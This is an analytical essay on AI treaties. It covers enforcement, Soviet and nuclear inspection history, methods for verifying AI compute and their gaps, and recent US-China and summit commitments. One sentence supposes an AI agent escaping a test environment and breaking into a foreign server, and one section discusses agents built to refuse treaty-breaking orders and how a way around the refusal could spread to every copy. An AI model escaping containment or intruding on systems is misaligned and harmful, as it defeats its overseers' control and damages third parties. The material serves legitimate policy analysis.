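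China may be better able than the United States to make its companies comply. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service, and a company has little chance of beating them in court. If China's leaders decided to comply with a cap on training runs, Chinese developers would probably follow it.

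That control gives other countries little protection if the leaders change their minds. The party directs both the regulators and the courts, and Chinese law bars courts from hearing lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. A forecaster should therefore assess a government's ability to enforce an agreement on companies separately from the ability of anyone in the country to enforce it on the government. China is strong in the first respect and very weak in the second. The United States is weaker in the first but stronger in the second, at least when a violation becomes public.

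### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government needs people to carry out a treaty violation, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents take over their work, that check could disappear. *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty.

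Suppose an official orders such an agent to start a training run five times larger than a treaty allows. The agent would compare the order with the treaty, interpret any unclear terms and refuse. Under the proposal, agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or states could write special rules and create a body to settle disputes. States would also be legally responsible for what their agents do. The arrangement is meant to let governments trust each other's agents without constantly monitoring the agents' orders, since that monitoring might expose military secrets.

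Relying on AI agents to refuse orders has one advantage over relying on soldiers or civil servants. A rule is harder to keep when many individuals can break it, as Morrow found for the laws of war. Thousands of copies of one agent would share the same training, so if one reliably refused an order, the rest probably would too. But for the same reason, anyone who found a way around the refusal could use it on every copy.

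The agents would find it hard to apply vague treaties. An agent could apply a numerical cap, but it could hardly refuse an order for not being "appropriate" under the Council of Europe's convention. Officials could also divide a forbidden project into tasks that each looked lawful, or have people do the sensitive part. *Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies.

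The more basic difficulty is that the government chooses which agents to use. It could show treaty-following agents to foreign visitors and give secret orders to other agents. An independent court can rule against the government's wishes, but the government could replace an agent that refused its orders. The proposal would therefore add little domestic enforcement unless someone outside the government's control could check the agents.

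If other states could make that check, agreeing to use such agents would be a costly signal, like submitting to strong courts. But even some sincere governments would refuse, fearing that an agent might misread the treaty during a crisis. Before relying on a government that accepted, its rivals would need to confirm that the agents refused forbidden orders and that the government had no other agents.

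## Inspection and secret violation

Governments can confirm such things only through verification, the ways other parties check whether a state is complying. In the earlier model of who signs, verification largely determines *q*, the chance that others detect a violation. If *F*, the penalty after detection, is 20, raising *q* from 10% to 30% raises the expected penalty from 2 to 6. A signature revealed nothing when the expected penalty was 2, but only compliers signed when it was 6.

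An arms control agreement's viability may depend on whether the parties can detect a significant violation, how soon they detect it and how they respond, according to *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The main treaties on biological and nuclear weapons opened for signature only four years apart, but they give other states very different chances of catching a violator.

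### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* points out that the convention has no mandatory inspections and no enforcement agency.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the country had decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger weapons programme, and was already violating the convention's most important provisions when it signed. The new programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or harder to treat.

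Most of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that the government set up in 1974. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, with perhaps another 15,000 at Defence Ministry sites. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of activity at any Biopreparat site. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* gives somewhat lower figures of 47 Biopreparat facilities and up to 60,000 people across all the Soviet biological weapons programmes.

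An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 68 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a Russian magazine reported an explosion at the facility that November and Western agencies later alleged a treaty violation, but Soviet officials refused to let independent scientists investigate. Other governments therefore had good reason to suspect a violation but had no proof.

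Better evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year, two decades after the Soviet signature. Russia then promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological sites but did not provide it. Under Vladimir Putin, the government has again denied that an offensive programme ever existed.

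### Why the Soviet Union took the risk

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, including a high probability of keeping the programme secret. Others were that scientists wanted money for modern biology and generals wanted any technology the Americans might have. The low chance of detection therefore made the violation possible but was not the only reason for it.

Signing may even have made detection less likely. Davis writes that after the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and states agreed on the convention, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved their experts to other work. In 1979, the year of the anthrax release, a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous". A signature that reassures other governments can lower *q*, which the earlier model treats as fixed.

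The lack of inspections also made it easier for Soviet officials to believe, or to say, that the United States was cheating. The Americans destroyed their stocks in front of journalists, but when the Soviet health minister toured their former laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that American weapons work continued. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme.

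Regular inspections of American sites might have weakened the case for a Soviet programme. But Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officials must have known that the United States had stopped its own programme, so for them the American threat may have been a pretext.

It is also unclear how much inspections of Soviet sites would have found. Much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and the convention allows defensive research. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had unusually broad powers in Iraq, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July 1995. Davis adds that the Soviet programme's leaders expected arms inspections to become more intrusive and planned small, mobile production units that inspectors could not find.

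### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The rest must accept safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, credits the agency's inspectors with helping to reveal secret activities in North Korea and Iran.

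Inspectors missed other violations. In 1991, coalition forces found an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that may have been less than a year from its first test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had concentrated on the sites and materials that states declared, so Iraq could accept its inspectors and develop weapons elsewhere. The agency has since tried to check that declarations are complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that 133 countries had concluded at the time of a CSIS count, strengthened those checks. Even so, the agency largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

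CSIS reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards. North Korea withdrew three years before its first nuclear test in 2006. The Soviet Union could violate the Biological Weapons Convention without leaving it because nobody was inspecting its laboratories. When inspectors are present, a government that wants to break the rules may have to expel them first, which warns other states.

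Other states still have to act on that warning. The NPT has no penalties of its own, so *F* depends on sanctions or military force from other governments. Doubling the chance of detection achieves little if nobody punishes the violator. This may help explain why Hoffman's review of treaties found better results for those with enforcement mechanisms, but found no detectable benefit from oversight and transparency.

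### Does the NPT reduce the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have prevented some of the expected spread, or it may have attracted mainly states that never wanted the bomb.

Earlier statistical studies did not settle whether the NPT reduces nuclear proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces a count of 13 quantitative studies, of which six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Results can change when a researcher moves a programme's start date or adds one case, because nuclear programmes are secret and few countries have had one.

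Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who made that count, tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Using data from 1970 to 2000, they matched members with non-members that had similar treaty preferences, as Lupu had done for human rights. The estimated chance that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

If members and non-members each made up half of the comparison, these figures imply that states that did not pursue the bomb were about 3.5 times as likely to be members as states that did. That is roughly comparable to the ratio of 3.4 in the IMF data, but more impressive because the states being compared already looked alike. Learning that a state was a member would still change a forecast only slightly, raising the chance of restraint from 96% to 99%, because few states pursue the bomb in any year.

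CSIS objects that the treaty's causal effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke for questions that cannot be answered with the available data. Some governments join because they never wanted the bomb. Others want it but join under pressure, and then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. A new leader may regret an inherited membership but be unable to expel the inspectors without revealing why. The treaty restrains only the governments that still want the bomb, but the data do not distinguish them from the other members, and every member has reason to say it never wanted the bomb.

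CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far and says a hidden cause would have to be quite large to reverse its direction. A weaker hidden cause, such as a private decision to give up nuclear weapons, could still explain much of the gap.

Researchers can also count only the programmes they know about. A secret weapons programme is a violation for a member but not for a country outside the treaty, so members have more reason to hide one. If they hide it successfully, the treaty will look more effective than it is. A similar study of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1988 would have had no proof that the Soviet Union, the convention's worst violator, was breaking it.

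The statistics and the history together make it likely that the NPT has restrained some states, though nobody can say how many. The history helps because it includes cases that selection cannot explain, in which inspectors found something and other governments acted on it. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because a government that considered a weapons programme but dropped it for fear of inspectors may have left no record.

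### Agreeing to inspection as a signal

Agreeing to intrusive inspection can be good evidence that a state intends to comply, even before an inspector arrives, because inspection is worse for a state that violates the agreement. Any inspected state has to host inspectors and risk exposing secrets, but a violator also risks being caught.

How much a state reveals about its later compliance by accepting inspections depends on what the inspectors may see. Iraq's acceptance of safeguards revealed little because the inspectors mostly went to sites that Iraq had declared. A state that plans to cheat runs a much greater risk of being caught if it allows short-notice visits to undeclared sites, so agreeing to such visits is stronger evidence that a state intends to comply.

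Refusing inspection is harder to interpret, because a state that complies may still have legitimate secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. An AI developer's most valuable secrets include its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

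The earlier model can include the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors. The willing state gained 4 from signing and lost nothing by complying. If inspections exposed secrets worth 5 to it, it would lose 1 by joining, so it would stay out. The unwilling state would also stay out, since it would lose 8 by complying and face an expected penalty of 6 for violating. An observer could not tell which state was willing. If inspectors could check compliance while exposing secrets worth only 1, the willing state would join and gain 3. The unwilling state would still stay out, and its refusal would now be stronger evidence that it was unwilling to comply.

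Protecting secrets during inspections therefore does more than make agreements easier to negotiate. It also takes away the best excuse for refusing.

Refusing an inspector after joining an agreement is more suspicious than declining to join. The state accepted the risk to its secrets when it agreed to inspections, so something has probably changed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that an uncooperative state is in violation. An AI agreement could also make refusal a breach, so that nobody would have to prove what the state was hiding.

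### What inspectors could check in an AI agreement

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips. The supply chain for these chips is narrow, so inspectors could track them from the factory, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Checking what the chips do is more like inspecting a biological laboratory, because a data centre can use the same hardware to serve ordinary customers or to train a forbidden model.

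*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how rival states such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. The table uses estimates from that paper and from Baker and colleagues.

| What to check | Possible method | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known chips | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Needs access to data centres | Could start at once |
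| Location of chips, without visits | Chips prove where they are by how fast they answer distant servers | An attacker who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location | Needs more secure chips |
| Large training runs at known sites | Operators log chip use, and inspectors re-run part of the work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Mostly years of research away |
| Test results for a model | Both sides run agreed tests in a sealed part of a chip | Tests may miss dangerous abilities | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |
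| Deployed models | Operators keep the weights inside monitored data centres | One stolen copy can run elsewhere | Difficult |
| Hidden data centres | Chip tracking, intelligence work and whistleblowers | May miss a well-kept secret | Partly available, with uncertain results |

Inspectors check for large training runs by adding up all the chip-days a data centre could have supplied, subtracting those they can account for, and seeing whether enough remain for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips running for 100 days, which gives 1 million chip-days, and a forbidden run needs 200,000. If inspectors confirm that permitted work used 850,000 chip-days, only 150,000 are left, so they can rule out a violation at that site.

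Several sites could still combine their leftover hours. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training one model across many data centres, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. They consider limiting the data connections between groups of chips a promising remedy. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but an outside link just large enough to send text to users. Training a model across many groups would then be very slow.

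Any such system would have gaps. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a smaller project could escape notice. As algorithms improve, more of those smaller projects will matter. Inspectors might also confirm that a model stayed below a computing limit or passed a test without knowing whether it was safe.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself:

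- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The first three will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

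The Soviet case shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers to expose violations. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but 15 years passed between its founding and Pasechnik's defection. The state barred its scientists from travelling abroad, and the KGB watched them. A secret would be harder to keep in a country whose engineers can travel and change employers. But an AI violation might take only months, so a whistleblower who came forward much sooner than Pasechnik could still be too late to stop it.

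Hardware could give quicker warnings if rivals trusted it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a security processor to each AI chip to report or restrict what the chip does. A government would worry that a rival's processor contained a back door. The two sides could design one together, or each could supply a processor and have the chip lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

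Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody tampered with the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of one in every thousand. If examiners always spot tampering, the chance of finding at least one of *n* tampered chips is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share they examine. That chance is about 10% for 100 tampered chips, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. The method therefore works best against a secret training run, which needs many chips. It would be nearly useless against smuggling out a finished model, since that may take only one tampered chip.

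*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre without relying on a processor that both sides trust. A device on the cable to the outside world would record the time and a hash (a short code computed from the data) of all traffic. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched these records. This would provide evidence of what the computers did, but inspectors would need other methods to decide whether that work broke the rules.

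On-site inspection is still the most practical option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the most demanding level of AI auditing, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible. Diplomats could therefore negotiate visits to data centres now, with no guarantee yet that the visits would expose a government determined to hide violations.

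Even if verification methods work, legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may decide whether a state lets inspectors in. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements by controlling hardware, deliberately leaves these objections out. A government that refuses a method because it doesn't work reveals little about its intentions, but that excuse will weaken as the methods improve.

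States could test some of these methods before they agree on a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial, since the United States already has a reason to check where its chips go and who uses them. Video inspections of data centres are relatively well established, while audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers would be new. A country that accepted such checks would do so partly to get the chips, but its record of cooperation would still help other governments judge whether it would admit inspectors under a later AI agreement.

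## What the AI signatures so far reveal

No government has yet agreed to admit inspectors under an AI agreement. Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, governments have endorsed summit declarations and statements on military AI and founded one organisation, and the United States and China have exchanged a few promises. No global AI safety treaty is in force, despite announcements of one on some websites.

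Officials usually endorse a declaration rather than sign it in the legal sense, but the likelihood ratio applies to both acts. The table lists the main commitments. Its numbers for Paris and the September 2026 call are initial counts, since other governments could join later.

| Commitment | Who joined | Who stayed out | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No country at the summit | Cooperation on risks from the most capable models |
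| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India | US and UK | Open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary work on access, skills and trustworthy AI |
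| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | China and Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight and a way to switch systems off |
| A Coruña text on military AI, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries at the summit | US and China | 20 principles on responsibility, testing and command |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | US | Membership of a new body in Shanghai |
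| Call for control of frontier models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | US and China | Mandatory testing, incident reporting and perhaps a new institution |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both | Not open to others | Talks and warnings about serious incidents |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both | Not open to others | Human involvement in major military decisions |

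The next table considers what would happen if a government ignored its commitment.

| Commitment | Cost of a breach | Could others see it? | Who could enforce it at home? | Did signing separate states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Criticism | Seldom, because the duties are vague | Legislatures and the press, by asking questions | Not by likely conduct |
| Military declarations | Criticism, perhaps distrust among allies | Rarely, since weapons tests are secret | Defence ministries and legislative committees | Yes for A Coruña, though weakly |
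| World AI Cooperation Organization | Standing with China and other members | Probably, for any membership duties | Mainly each government itself | By diplomatic alignment |
| Call for control | Embarrassment at failing to do what they ask of others | Partly, through laws and published reports | Regulators, where a law gives them power | By views on AI governance |
| US-China channel | The other side may stop sharing warnings | Only if it learns of the incident elsewhere | Congress in the US, party leaders in China | No, both agreed |
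| US-China understanding | Distrust or a matching response | Hardly, because it depends on secret command systems | The same | No, both agreed |

### Signatures at the summits

All 28 countries at the Bletchley summit endorsed its declaration, so endorsement could not help distinguish which of them were more likely to comply (the likelihood ratio was 1). The countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they would work together to understand the danger. A government that did little afterwards could still claim to be cooperating. China's endorsement was evidence that Beijing would discuss catastrophic risk at a summit led by a Western government, but not of how strictly it would regulate its own developers.

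The split between governments over the Paris statement did not match how careful they are with AI. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign. Britain also declined, but it complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was following the United States. But Britain went on testing advanced models at a government institute, which makes it look like a sincere non-signatory. An observer who read both refusals as warnings would probably have been wrong about Britain.

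A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose initiatives are voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. If a government can endorse a declaration while publicly rejecting the idea behind such declarations, it gives up very little by endorsing one.

### Two decisions in February 2026

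Military declarations are a better test, because the same governments joined some and refused others. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible military AI. In Seoul the next year, 61 endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 countries endorsed a longer list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

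The number of signatories fell from about 60 to 35 as the text became more specific, as one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about depth. But the American government changed between the second and third summits, and its relations with Europe worsened, so the wording may not be the main reason for the fall.

The American and Chinese refusals to endorse the A Coruña text look more informative because both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration later that month. Neither text is binding or carries a penalty, so governments that saw no drawback to endorsing declarations would have endorsed both for the praise. The United States and China refused the one that described how their armed forces should behave. A declaration can therefore have some drawback for a government even without legal force, and endorsing the A Coruña text is weak evidence that a government's military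 can accept its principles.

Refusing to sign doesn't mean a government will behave worse. The Pentagon issued its own directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023, so American rules may already overlap with the text. Many of the 35 signatories have little advanced military AI to restrain. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries press ahead. States with the most capable weapons feel that pressure most, and their refusals may reflect distrust of each other more than plans for reckless use.

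### Signing with China, or signing without either power

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the only item in the table with a formal founding agreement. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the organization's aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The article, from Chinese state media, mentions no limit on what members may build. Unless the agreement contains stricter duties, a member probably wouldn't break it by training a dangerous model, though it might by failing to pay its dues.

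China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and no country had formally announced it would join until the ceremony, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Because joining was a choice, it reveals something about the members, but mostly that their governments want closer ties with China on AI, perhaps in the hope of technology or training. Russia's signature should hardly change a forecast of how the Russian army will use AI.

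Norway and Finland led a call for control of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. When the President of the Republic of Finland published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed it. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

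The leaders made three requests:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents;
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

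The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures. Few of the leaders who signed would have to restrain a company in their own country, because American companies build the strongest models and Chinese companies the best open ones. Iceland and Kenya, for example, would give up nothing under a cap on very large training runs. The signatures are therefore good evidence of what these leaders would support in a negotiation, but they don't tell us much about how the leaders would act under a limit that restricted their own companies.

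The European Commission is an exception because it can already demand information and tests from companies that sell models in Europe, so critics can compare its words with its actions. Every signatory can also act on the second request. If a model causes a serious incident in Germany or Singapore, others can ask whether that country's government shared a report on it.

Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the call, so governments evidently do not have to choose between them. A government that endorses proposals from rival camps may be keen on AI governance or may just want to be included in every initiative, and only its conduct after signing can show which.

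### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

The United States and China, the states that matter most for an agreement on the largest models, have moved slowly, mostly through spoken statements or summaries. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. They then discussed AI in September, alongside trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

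A summit in Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue and a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, both of which the two governments described in public summaries. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. Neither government has made clear which incidents would call for a warning (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026) added in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

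Without a threshold for reporting incidents, neither side can easily accuse the other of a breach. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment, as some already have, and breaks into a server in China. The company tells the US government, which tells nobody. China will find out only if it detects the intrusion itself, and the US government can then reply that the incident was not serious enough to report.

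Both governments also have reasons to join the talks that are unrelated to restraint. Former American officials told Chow that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn about American systems. A government would therefore want to attend even if it planned to ignore every shared standard.

Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further on military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the rule more narrowly, as one against launching a "major military operation" without human involvement.

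These versions differ greatly. A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second. The second requires almost nothing, since neither army is likely to start a major operation without a general ordering it. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan that software wrote. A forecaster can be nearly certain that both countries will keep the narrow version, and could have been nearly certain in October too.

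Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. That broke no promise, but it is a reminder that each side still wants to slow the other down. A limit on both would have to hold despite that.

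### Promises with a date

The AI declarations contain few promises with deadlines, which are easier to check than promises to cooperate, and the results so far are uneven.

- **Meet again in 2024.** The Bletchley countries promised another meeting within a year, and South Korea and Britain held it in May 2024.
- **Propose thresholds before Paris.** In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, such as real help in making biological weapons, with proposals ready for discussion by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and governments have still not agreed on any.
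- **Hold a US-China exchange in November 2026.** Public reports do not settle whether it took place.

The third case shows how much a preposition can matter. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and China's State Council as saying "in November 2026". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plan was to share testing methods and set up the alert channel. The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, and either government could call that conversation the exchange. But AsiaOne's report on Bessent's account mentions no session of officials on testing methods, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)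 describes an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. Based on those talks, a forecaster should expect the United States and China to hold a first meeting in a new dialogue, but should be much less confident about a third or fourth.

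Governments have kept their promises to meet more reliably than their one promise to agree on substance. With so few cases, this is only a rough pattern, but it is what Downs and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect, since meeting requires little of a government while a threshold could stop a product. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Naming the officials who answer the incident channel would be a small step that outsiders could check.

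### Are the declarations empty, or an early stage?

One argument that the AI signatures are empty is that between Bletchley and New Delhi, as the number of countries signing rose from 28 to 86, the main focus shifted from severe risk to access, skills and economic benefits. The reverse happened with the ozone agreements. Hardly any AI declaration contains a numerical commitment, and none provides for inspections. A government can gain credit at home for attending a summit and then regulate nothing, much as in Vreeland's account of the torture convention. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls in September but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. He was speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

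Weak agreements may also do harm. Western governments cut intelligence work on biological weapons after the Soviet Union joined the convention that banned them. Nobody has shown that AI declarations have had a similar effect, but a legislature that believes diplomats are handling the problem has less reason to pass a law.

People who think declarations build norms can point to ideas that lasted. Ministers in Seoul failed to agree on thresholds, yet the September 2026 call proposes an institution that would convene states when AI crosses them. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, at least by Bessent's account, Xi and a Republican president extended the idea to other major military operations. An American promise that survives a change of president is worth more than an untested one, even if it requires little.

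Declarations also produced institutions that still work and don't depend on anyone complying with a rule. The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, written by a large group of independent experts, and to government institutes that test models and compare methods. Regular talks don't depend on compliance either, and Kelly and colleagues argue that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A phone line that officials have used for minor warnings is more likely to work in an emergency than one they have never tried.

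Countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration were more likely than others to join the September 2026 call. They made up 10 of the 20 countries on the call's first list (50%), but only 18 of the other 173 UN members (about 10%), a likelihood ratio of almost 5. A similar comparison for states that ratified the ozone agreements early gives a ratio of about 20.

Even a ratio of 5 overstates how much the Bletchley signatures reveal about later compliance. Britain chose whom to invite and favoured countries with an interest in AI, which were already more likely to endorse a later call. Every invited country signed, so the ratio reflects being invited as much as signing. Endorsing the later call also requires very little of a country. The Bletchley countries that have not endorsed it include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, where much of the world's advanced AI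 development takes place.

It is probably too early to choose between the two views. The ozone parties went from a research agreement to binding cuts in two years, but they had a measurable hole in the ozone layer, substitutes for the chemicals and a small industry to regulate. Three years after Bletchley, the AI texts require no more of states than they did then. They would look more like an early stage of binding rules if a later text set a numerical limit that constrained an American or Chinese company, or if a government changed a decision and cited a declaration as the reason.

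### Would signing a stronger treaty be informative?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would require more of states. Whether observers could learn anything from a state's signature on one depends on what the state would have to give up, and when.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and suggests a conditional treaty. A developer that wanted to train a model using more than a set amount of computation would have to accept audits of the model, its security and its management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Development could continue as long as the auditors were satisfied, which makes the treaty easier to accept than a ban.

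That is also its weakness as a signal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every state gains 4 by signing and sees a one-in-ten chance that auditors will ever order it to stop. A careful state would lose 5 by stopping and a reckless one would lose 30, while the expected penalty for defying an order is 6. The careful state would therefore obey an order, and the reckless one would defy it. But on the day of signing, the expected loss is only 0.5 for the careful state (a tenth of 5) and 0.6 for the reckless one (a tenth of 6). Both states sign, so their signatures don't show which of them would comply.

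A higher penalty would not fix this. If the penalty were 40, the reckless state would obey an order to stop, because it would lose only 30 by stopping. Its expected loss at signing would be 3, still less than the gain of 4, so it would sign as before. The treaty would control its behaviour, but observers could not have learned that from the signature.

Early audits could make signing more informative. If the treaty admitted a state only after auditors had examined its most capable existing models, a reckless state might expect a one-in-two chance of a stop order. With a penalty of 40, its expected loss would be 15 and it would stay out, while the careful state would lose little and join. The IMF's vetting before Article VIII worked similarly. But a demanding entrance test can keep out the states whose behaviour most needs to change.

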